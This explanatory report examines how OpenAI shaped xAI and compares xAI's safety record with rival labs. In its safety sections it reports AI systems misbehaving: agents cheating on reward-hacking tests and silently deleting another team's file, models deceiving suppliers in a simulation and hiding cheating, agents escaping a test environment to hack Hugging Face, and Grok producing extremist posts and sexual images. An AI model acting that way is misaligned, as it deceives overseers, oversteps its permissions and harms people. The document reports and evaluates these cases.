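ChatGPT was OpenAI's largest contribution to xAI. It showed Musk what kind of product to sell, and it made investors willing to fund a competitor. OpenAI was a smaller source of people, since only two of the eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had worked there. Some of Grok's training text also came from OpenAI's models, though nobody outside xAI knows how much.

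How much each contribution matters depends on what xAI would have had without OpenAI. If Musk could have hired the same engineer from Google, the engineer's time at OpenAI matters less.

### The founding team

The two founders from OpenAI were Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, had spent nearly two years on OpenAI's technical staff and had also worked at DeepMind, according to *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023).

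| Founding researcher | Earlier employers |
|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind |
| Christian Szegedy | Google |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google |
| Zihang Dai | Google |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto |

Seven of the eleven had worked at Google or DeepMind, so xAI drew far more of its talent from Google than from OpenAI. Ba was the best-known academic. Business2Community described him as an assistant professor who had studied under Geoffrey Hinton. The paper he co-wrote on Adam, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, has more than 95,000 citations.

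The number of team members who came from OpenAI may understate its influence. On its launch page, quoted by Engadget, xAI said its team had worked on or led six breakthroughs: AlphaStar, AlphaCode, Inception, Minerva, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The last two are the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Someone who has helped train such a model knows which experiments failed, and that could save a new lab months. But the other four came from Google and DeepMind, and one of them, Minerva, was a large language model that Google had trained to solve math problems. Musk could therefore have found people with much of the same experience if OpenAI had never existed, and he could probably still have hired Babuschkin, from DeepMind.

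It is harder to say whether they would have joined xAI. Szegedy had been at Google for nearly 13 years when he left for a company with no product. Without the excitement that followed ChatGPT, he and others might have stayed where they were.

All eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Musk had said that xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Whatever Babuschkin and Kosic brought from OpenAI therefore matters more for the early versions of Grok than for xAI today.

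xAI did hire from OpenAI again after the founding. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin blamed an unnamed former OpenAI employee for the change, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. It was an odd thing to stress for someone who used to work at OpenAI himself.

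### Training on OpenAI's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. To distill ChatGPT, a lab sends it a large set of prompts, such as programming problems or requests for advice. The lab then throws out the bad answers, like code that doesn't run, and trains its own model on the rest.

During that training, the lab's model takes a prompt and predicts ChatGPT's answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. If ChatGPT's next word was "because" and the model gave that word a 10 percent chance, training adjusts the model's weights to raise that chance. After enough examples, the model answers new prompts much as ChatGPT would.

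Distilling a model is far cheaper than producing good answers from scratch. OpenAI paid people to write and rate answers until ChatGPT became helpful, and a lab that distills ChatGPT gets some of that benefit for the price of asking it questions. But the lab's model first has to learn language and facts from a huge amount of other text, and xAI needed its own computers for that. Musk had invested in 10,000 GPUs before he launched Grok, according to The Hindu.

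On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. He replied that AI companies generally do this to each other. When the lawyers asked if that meant yes, he said, "Partly." He added that using other companies' models to validate one's own was standard practice.

Musk was right that distillation is common. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) agreed, but added that the industry was becoming less tolerant of it and that the United States had accused China of industrial espionage for doing it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. He had admitted only to the distillation, though he would have trouble defending that distinction. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's own terms are similar.

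"Partly" could mean that xAI used OpenAI's models to check a few thousand answers, or that much of what made Grok a usable chatbot came from them. Musk did not say which versions of Grok he meant.

People had suspected something like this since December 2023, when xAI was starting to offer Grok to paying X users in the United States. One user posted a screenshot in which Grok refused a request because of "OpenAI's use case policy." In another, Grok told a user to contact OpenAI's support team. Babuschkin explained that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up while training Grok on web data. He called it a huge surprise, said the problem was very rare and promised to fix it in future versions.

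This explanation is plausible, because ChatGPT was a year old by then and its users had posted many of its answers online, including its refusals. But Daily Dot reported that many people were unconvinced. Babuschkin also assured users that "no OpenAI code was used to make Grok," which did not rule out deliberate training on OpenAI's answers. Musk's testimony makes such training more likely than it seemed in 2023, but he gave no dates, so his testimony does not show that Babuschkin was wrong about this episode.

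Even by Babuschkin's account, OpenAI had changed how Grok behaved. Fortune (2023) reported that a month earlier, Musk had promoted Grok's sense of humor with a screenshot in which it sarcastically offered to look up a recipe for homemade cocaine. A stock refusal under a competitor's policy did not fit the product he was promoting. If Grok learned some of its caution from ChatGPT, it may have been more careful than a chatbot xAI would have built without any text from OpenAI.

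xAI could have replaced most of this material. It could have distilled Google's models, or paid more people to write and check examples. It already employed many such people, and data annotation was its largest division until it laid off 500 of them in September 2025. Anthropic's models are a less certain substitute, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and it might not exist without OpenAI either.

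### A chatbot to sell

In 2018 Musk wanted to fund AI research by selling more self-driving cars. In November 2023 he offered a chatbot, Grok, through an X subscription that cost $16 a month on the web, Fortune reported.

Musk's own addition was real-time access to posts on X, which he called "a massive advantage over other models." This access made Grok better at discussing the day's news than a chatbot limited to its training data, but Grok was still recognizably the same kind of product as ChatGPT.

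Someone else would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually if OpenAI had not. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but had not made it widely available when ChatGPT came out. Without ChatGPT, Musk might have had to wait years for a product to imitate, or risk releasing the first one himself.

By 2026 xAI was also following Anthropic. On 13 March Musk admitted that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. In July, when xAI published the code of its own programming tool, Willison found that parts were "ported from" other projects, apparently in line with their open-source licenses. He guessed that Grok might switch between these parts when it detected a programmer's existing settings for Codex, Claude or Cursor. Such borrowing is normal in software and is weak evidence that xAI depended on any one company.

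### The investors

ChatGPT also changed how much money an AI company could raise, and xAI benefited greatly. Beltran (2025) called AI the biggest revolution to hit Wall Street since OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

| Date | Event | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First funding round | $135 million | $673 million |
| May 2024 | Second round | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | Third round | $6 billion | $50 billion |
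| March 2025 | Merger with X | None | $80 billion, not counting X |
| Mid-2025 | Sale of shares and debt | About $10 billion, half of it debt | More than $120 billion, including X |
| January 2026 | Series E round | $2 billion from Tesla, plus money from others | About $230 billion, including X |
| February 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX | None | $250 billion, including X |

xAI's valuation rose about 36-fold in the six months after its first funding round. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI had been doing research for more than three years. xAI raised six times as much in a single round, about six months after it released its first chatbot. By the end of 2024, its investors included BlackRock, Fidelity and the venture capital firm Sequoia.

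Investors backed xAI partly because of the boom and partly because of Musk. Many had seen him build Tesla and SpaceX and would have listened to him about almost any venture. Even during the boom, raising money took some effort. In December 2023, xAI reported that it had raised only $135 million of an offering of up to $1 billion. It raised billions after it had released Grok.

Musk could also draw on his other companies. In December 2023 he had Nvidia redirect 12,000 AI chips from Tesla to X, with some of X's later orders going to Tesla in exchange. In 2025 SpaceX agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, and Tesla invested the same amount in January 2026. Tesla shareholders have sued Musk over Tesla's investment, arguing that he directed their money into his own private venture.

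Without ChatGPT, Musk could still have paid for a lab the size xAI was in 2023 from his own fortune. But he would have found it much harder to raise $12 billion, mostly from outsiders, by the end of 2024, less than two years after founding xAI. OpenAI unintentionally made that fundraising easier, which was probably the most important thing it did for xAI.

### A plan to make rivals harder to fund

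Altman had wanted OpenAI to discourage new competitors. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he emailed OpenAI's board about its open-source strategy. He wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, before Stability, the startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He expected the release to discourage other developers from publishing models of similar strength, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded." Willison (2026) published the email after it emerged in Musk's lawsuit.

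Altman may have meant some of this as a safety measure. If fewer companies release powerful models, fewer can make a dangerous mistake. But the remark about funding is hard to read as anything but a wish for less competition, even if he also thought less competition would be safer.

The plan cannot have affected xAI much, because xAI did not exist yet. OpenAI did not release an open language model of this kind until August 2025, after xAI had raised more than $20 billion in shares and debt. Musk's federal suit also accused OpenAI of pressing investors not to fund rivals, but that accusation never reached the jury.

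The email weakens the argument that others would have built advanced AI whatever OpenAI did. Altman thought OpenAI's choices could affect how many competitors appeared and what they released. If he was right, the OpenAI influence that makes xAI a doubtful guide to a world without OpenAI affects other labs too.

### The dispute over Cursor

Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX bought Cursor to get a coding tool that could compete with Codex, Claude Code and others. Cursor's users can choose between models from several companies, and OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract on 12 November and would not provide new models before then.

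OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited Musk's testimony about distillation and said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI. It also said that its upcoming model, Astra, required a new level of accountability. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

OpenAI had good reason to worry, because the owner of a coding tool that sits between the programmer and the model could in principle save the model's answers and train a competing model on them. But the cutoff would also have hurt a competitor of Codex, and it would not have completely removed this risk. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). OpenAI may have felt safer applying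 its standard terms to each developer than relying on a special contract with SpaceX.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, the agreement strengthens the protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

Technical changes may have made the agreement easier. A Korean news report (송, 2026) connects the agreement to OpenAI's work against distillation. OpenAI had tested how often six attacking models could extract a model's protected reasoning, the intermediate steps it goes through before answering. On average, they succeeded in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Such a drop would make the reasoning much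 harder to copy, but a company could still train on the visible answers.

xAI would have survived the cutoff. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which the two companies had built together, as Constantin noted in August in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Losing OpenAI's models would have made Cursor less attractive to some programmers, but it would not have stopped xAI from developing its own.

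Investors' enthusiasm would have been harder to replace than anything else xAI got from OpenAI, because it depended on someone releasing a chatbot as successful as ChatGPT.

| Channel | Evidence that it shaped xAI | Likely substitute without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Founding researchers | Strong, but only for two of eleven | More researchers from Google and DeepMind |
| Deliberate distillation | Strong that it happened, weak on how much | Google's models, or more paid annotators |
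| ChatGPT text on the web | Fairly strong, since Babuschkin acknowledged it | Other web text, with fewer chatbot refusals in it |
| The chatbot as a product | Strong | A chatbot from Google or another lab, probably later |
| Investors' money | Strong on timing, though Musk's reputation also helped | Musk's own fortune and companies, with less from outsiders |
| Altman's plan to discourage rivals | Strong on his intent, very weak on any effect | None needed |
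| OpenAI's models in Cursor | Strong, but only since August 2026 | Grok, and models from other labs |

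## How has xAI behaved on safety?

xAI has a worse safety record than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on most of the measures that cover all four. It adopted safety policies later, released two major models without safety reports, and ran a chatbot that praised Hitler and made sexual images of real people. But one of Google's models cheated more often than Grok in the latest tests, and Musk supported a strict safety law that OpenAI and Google opposed.

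### Rules that began at rival labs

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The lab picks a danger, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decides how much help from a model would be too much. It then tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the lab is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

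Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

Governments have since turned much of this into law. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now draws on and refers to the companies' frameworks. California has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice with similar provisions.

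xAI met the Seoul deadline with an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and promised a revised policy within three months. The revision took six.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

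xAI deserves some credit for the numbers, because most frameworks have few. But the second limit was very lenient. A model could lie in 49 percent of cases and still pass, which is an odd standard for a company that treats truth-seeking as its theory of safety.

California's law influenced the next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). In August, xAI had focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The new version uses California's definition, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. xAI updated the document on 30 December, two days before the law took effect.

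xAI also borrowed from its rivals directly. It measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, with a method that it credits to Anthropic. It cites the best practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

The June 2026 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), takes its terms from the European code and covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the same four risks, to meet specific legal duties. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence of how much either company would have done voluntarily.

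In June xAI also promised to proceed with a model only if its risks were "acceptable," but it dropped the two numerical limits, so outsiders can no longer check what "acceptable" means. It did become more worried about hacking. In December it had relied on training Grok to refuse criminal requests, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

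### Releasing the model before the safety report

A system card reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, and labs normally publish one when they release a model. xAI calls its system cards "model cards," and it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one. The company said it had run internal tests, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) six weeks after the release, on the same day as its framework.

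xAI then became more punctual. It published cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, on the days it released them. But in July 2026 it launched Grok 4.5 with no card and no safety results, Forkast reported, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* came later.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public that same week, with a card that described how the model had claimed to have done work it had not done and had taken destructive actions nobody asked for. Forkast adds that Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, released in 2023.

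The US government prompted some of OpenAI's caution with GPT-5.6. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do. OpenAI and Google have also published safety reports late or not at all. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing an early version.

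xAI's reports have grown more detailed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* runs to about 40 pages and has sections on child safety, self-harm, weapons and honesty. A detailed report doesn't make a model safe, but it gives outsiders more to criticize.

### A failing grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of AI, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. Musk signed the pause letter it organized in 2023 and gave it $10 million in 2015, so it has no obvious reason to be hard on him. Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They gave xAI an F, scoring it 0.65 on a scale where a C is 2 and an A is 4.

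xAI had earned a D, with 1.23 points, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) a year earlier, when it was ahead of Meta. By July 2026 it had fallen behind Meta and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It failed outright on current harms, governance and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more powerful AI. Its highest grade in any area was a D.

The reviewers found some of xAI's analysis of threats useful. Their main complaint was that xAI had no defined decision-maker for safety and no body to advise or audit it, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding." They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it actively hires safety researchers, but it doesn't say how many it has.

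There are three reasons to discount the grade a little. The institute added indicators for major incidents and military use after its previous edition, so xAI's grade fell partly because the institute measured different things. It collected evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before xAI released its latest framework and the Grok 4.6 card. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, and one indicator rewards companies for answering. None of this seems likely to explain the 1.6-point gap between xAI and OpenAI.

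Even Anthropic, which came first, got only a C+ from the reviewers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board."

### The Hitler posts

On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, the version of Grok that answers users on X began posting antisemitic comments. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with a person who had supposedly celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, Grok recommended Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler." xAI deleted many of the posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and apologized on 12 July for its "horrific behavior."

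xAI had just changed Grok's instructions in two relevant ways. One was the published instruction about politically incorrect claims, which applied only to claims that Grok could support. The other appeared in xAI's apology. It described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct," and related lines told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok echo extremist posts when it should have refused to respond. They were active for 16 hours.

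Willison noticed that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI had presented its openness about prompts as a safeguard. Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI had blamed an unauthorized change and promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from changing them without review.

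Other labs have shipped bad changes too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. xAI's own framework cites OpenAI's account of that mistake. But the Hitler posts reflect worse on xAI's care, because xAI had been warned in May that a few lines of instructions could cause a public disaster.

### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, X made it easy for anyone to have Grok edit a photo posted on the site. Users soon asked Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and it posted the results publicly, often under the woman's own photo. Some of the pictures were of children.

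The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

There are reasons for caution about the campaign group's estimate. Each image in the sample stood for 230 others, so the figure for children depends on about 100 pictures. The group counted swimwear as sexualized and did not check whether the original photos were already revealing. X had also sued the group in 2023 and lost. But the Times used a narrower definition and still estimated well over a million sexualized images. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors.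 That could be true even if both estimates are right, because most of the requests were for underwear or swimwear.

xAI was slow to stop it. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's public image tool to paying subscribers, which left the practice available to anyone willing to pay. Only on 14 January did it announce that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

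By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was investigating X. California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission began formal proceedings later that month. On 1 December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

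In November 2025, weeks before the scandal, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) stated that filters rejected requests involving child sexual abuse material. The statement was not necessarily false, because the card covered a language model and the image tool was a different product. But it shows that a reassuring model card can contain little information about the product people end up using.

Rivals' chatbots had some of the same weakness. Wired reported in December 2025 that users had got Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to alter pictures of women to show them in bikinis. But xAI had attached its tool to a social network with hundreds of millions of users and published the pictures automatically. X could have prevented the damage without any new research by switching the feature off on the first day.

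### Tests of the models themselves

Policies and scandals are hard to compare, but some tests give each company's models the same tasks. Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results from one of these, Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, that November. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.97, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.91 and Grok 4 0.84.

Most of Grok 4's deficit came from HarmBench, one of the benchmark's five tests, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Grok scored 0.40, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Gemini. On the other four tests, Grok averaged 0.95 and each of its three rivals averaged 0.98.

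The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures "reward hacking," in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that makes a task look finished without doing it properly. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep them private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, repeating each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up storage space that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

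Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs, the second-worst result of the 20 models tested, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, cheating in 62.8 percent of runs. Two other Google models cheated much less often: the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Because results can vary this much within one company, a single Grok model's result is weak evidence about xAI's methods in general. It is better evidence about the product xAI was selling, which Deutscher (2026) had reported on in September in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

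| Measure | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safety framework | February 2025, as a draft | December 2023 | September 2023 | May 2024 |
| Safety index, July 2025 | D (1.23) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.64) | C- (1.76) |
| Safety index, July 2026 | F (0.65) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) |
| HELM Safety, November 2025 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Runs with cheating, December 2026 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

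Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined the board of OpenAI, which did best on the test, in 2024. This connection is a reason for other groups to repeat the test, although it would not explain why Anthropic also did well. The scenarios are meant to expose cheating, so Grok presumably cheats on fewer than half of the jobs that ordinary users give it.

The companies can also look much more alike on other tests. In September 2026, the testing company Andon Labs had models simulate running a vending-machine business for a year. The company reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic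 on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### Support for one law and a lawsuit against another

The best evidence that Musk is more responsible than his rivals is his support for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue them if those models caused serious harm. On 26 August 2024, Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic won amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

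Musk's support for the bill was probably sincere, though it could be read as an attempt to slow down the market leader, which he had sued again three weeks earlier. The bill would almost certainly have covered xAI too, since xAI was spending heavily on Colossus at the time. Musk had also been calling for AI regulation for years before he had a competitor to hurt.

xAI has been much less friendly to rules about data. On 29 December 2025, a day before it updated its framework to comply with one California law, it sued to block another. This one requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued.

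The two positions are compatible. A list of training data might help artists whose work an AI company has copied, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. xAI made the same distinction in Europe in July 2025, when it signed the safety chapter of the EU code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three.

OpenAI's leaders have their own record of resisting regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started with more than $100 million from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the fund's aim as spending enough on politicians to discourage AI regulation. Brockman gave his money personally, but he is one of the most senior people at OpenAI.

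The other labs have moved toward Musk's 2023 view that a pause would be good but unrealistic. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. All three would require competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time.

### The best case for xAI

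The most persuasive defense of xAI is that it has created less danger than its rivals, even if their safety paperwork is better. Grok has usually been less capable than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a weaker model needs fewer precautions against helping someone build a weapon or escaping control. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

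ChatGPT's users have suffered serious harm too, if the lawsuits against OpenAI are right. Several families say the chatbot encouraged suicides. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Hashim and Irwin. If people judged OpenAI only by its worst incidents, as they often judge xAI, it would look reckless as well.

xAI's defenders can also point out that it is a young company that has been catching up. OpenAI published its first safety framework eight years after its founding. xAI took less than two years to produce a draft, though it had three rivals' policies to copy. It never made the ambitious pledges to pause that its rivals later abandoned, apart from the general one in Seoul, so it had fewer promises to break.

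This defense is strongest for catastrophic risks, where xAI's less capable models may have made its weaker policies less dangerous so far. It is getting weaker as xAI trains larger models, and xAI now accepts that frontier models can help hackers. The defense does not apply to the sexual images at all, because they required only an ordinary image editor and a social network, and xAI left the feature on for weeks.

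## Would Musk have built a frontier lab if OpenAI had never existed?

Musk would probably have built a frontier lab eventually, but probably not as early as 2016. He feared Google's AI before OpenAI existed and had already tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. But he left OpenAI in 2018 convinced that it would fail, and then took five years to start his own general AI lab.

The answer also depends on why OpenAI never existed. If Musk had stopped worrying about AI, he would have had no reason to build anything. A more useful scenario is that Altman never proposes the lab in May 2015 and nobody else does that year, but Musk has the same fears and money.

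### Musk and DeepMind

Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, according to Isaacson. Hassabis then visited SpaceX's rocket factory, where Musk told him that settling Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilization on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding AI to those threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

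At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise enough money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet, trying to win Hassabis over. Musk argued that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. According to Business Insider, Google paid $500 million, and Musk's attempt never reached DeepMind's board.

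Musk's attempt to keep DeepMind away from Google is the best evidence that he might have entered the field without OpenAI, because he made it more than a year before Altman's proposal. But it doesn't show that he wanted to run a lab. The attempt collapsed before anyone had to decide who would be in charge, and Musk did not then hire researchers to build a replacement.

Musk tried persuasion instead. Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member, but it met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. He hosted dinners about how to counter Google and make AI safer. In May 2015 he met President Obama alone and suggested regulating AI. He came away thinking that Obama understood the danger but would not act on it.

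Altman proposed the lab in the message of 25 May 2015 that opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, and Musk's first reply was lukewarm. Isaacson instead makes OpenAI sound like Musk's own next step, writing that Musk "then turned to Sam Altman." Musk may still have helped to form the idea for the lab, since Fortune (2026) reported that the two men spent weeks discussing their fears before they founded OpenAI.

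### The Tesla plans of 2017 and 2018

Musk had doubts about OpenAI within a year of its launch. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move." Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the email, which is a trial exhibit. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to direct Tesla's computer-vision work. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," he wrote, "but it had to be done."

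After the talks about a for-profit OpenAI broke down that September, Musk began exploring a much broader AI effort at Tesla. Late in the year, Shivon Zilis outlined an event to announce that Tesla was building "a world-leading AI lab (?)" to rival DeepMind and Facebook's AI group. The outline appears in *Elon Musk tried to hire OpenAI founders to start AI unit* (2026), a copy of a Financial Times report. The question mark is in Zilis's original, and she may have been unsure of the wording or of whether Tesla was building such a lab at all.

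By early 2018 Zilis had listed nine possible ways of reaching AGI, most of them through Tesla. One was to have Altman run AI at Tesla. She testified that a Tesla board seat for Altman was also "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). Another idea was to hire Hassabis to run AI at Tesla. This is surprising, because Musk feared that Hassabis would create an AI dictatorship. Zilis may have thought Hassabis would be less dangerous working for Musk. It may also have been a passing thought, since Techzine reported her testimony that a great many structures were under discussion.

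Musk also wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and OpenAI says he promised it a billion-dollar budget right away. After that plan failed, he texted Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla and expected more to follow. This was in February 2018, around the time he told his co-founders he was leaving the board. He added that OpenAI had "little chance" of being a serious force if he focused on Tesla's AI.

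According to OpenAI, Musk said when he left that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he was going to build it himself. OpenAI published this account in March 2024, days after he sued, when it suited the company to portray him as a competitor. But private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI later released, support it. In them, Brockman worried about what would happen if Musk "starts a competitor." The notes also record Brockman asking why they should accept a similar effort at Tesla, and Altman answering that it "won't work."

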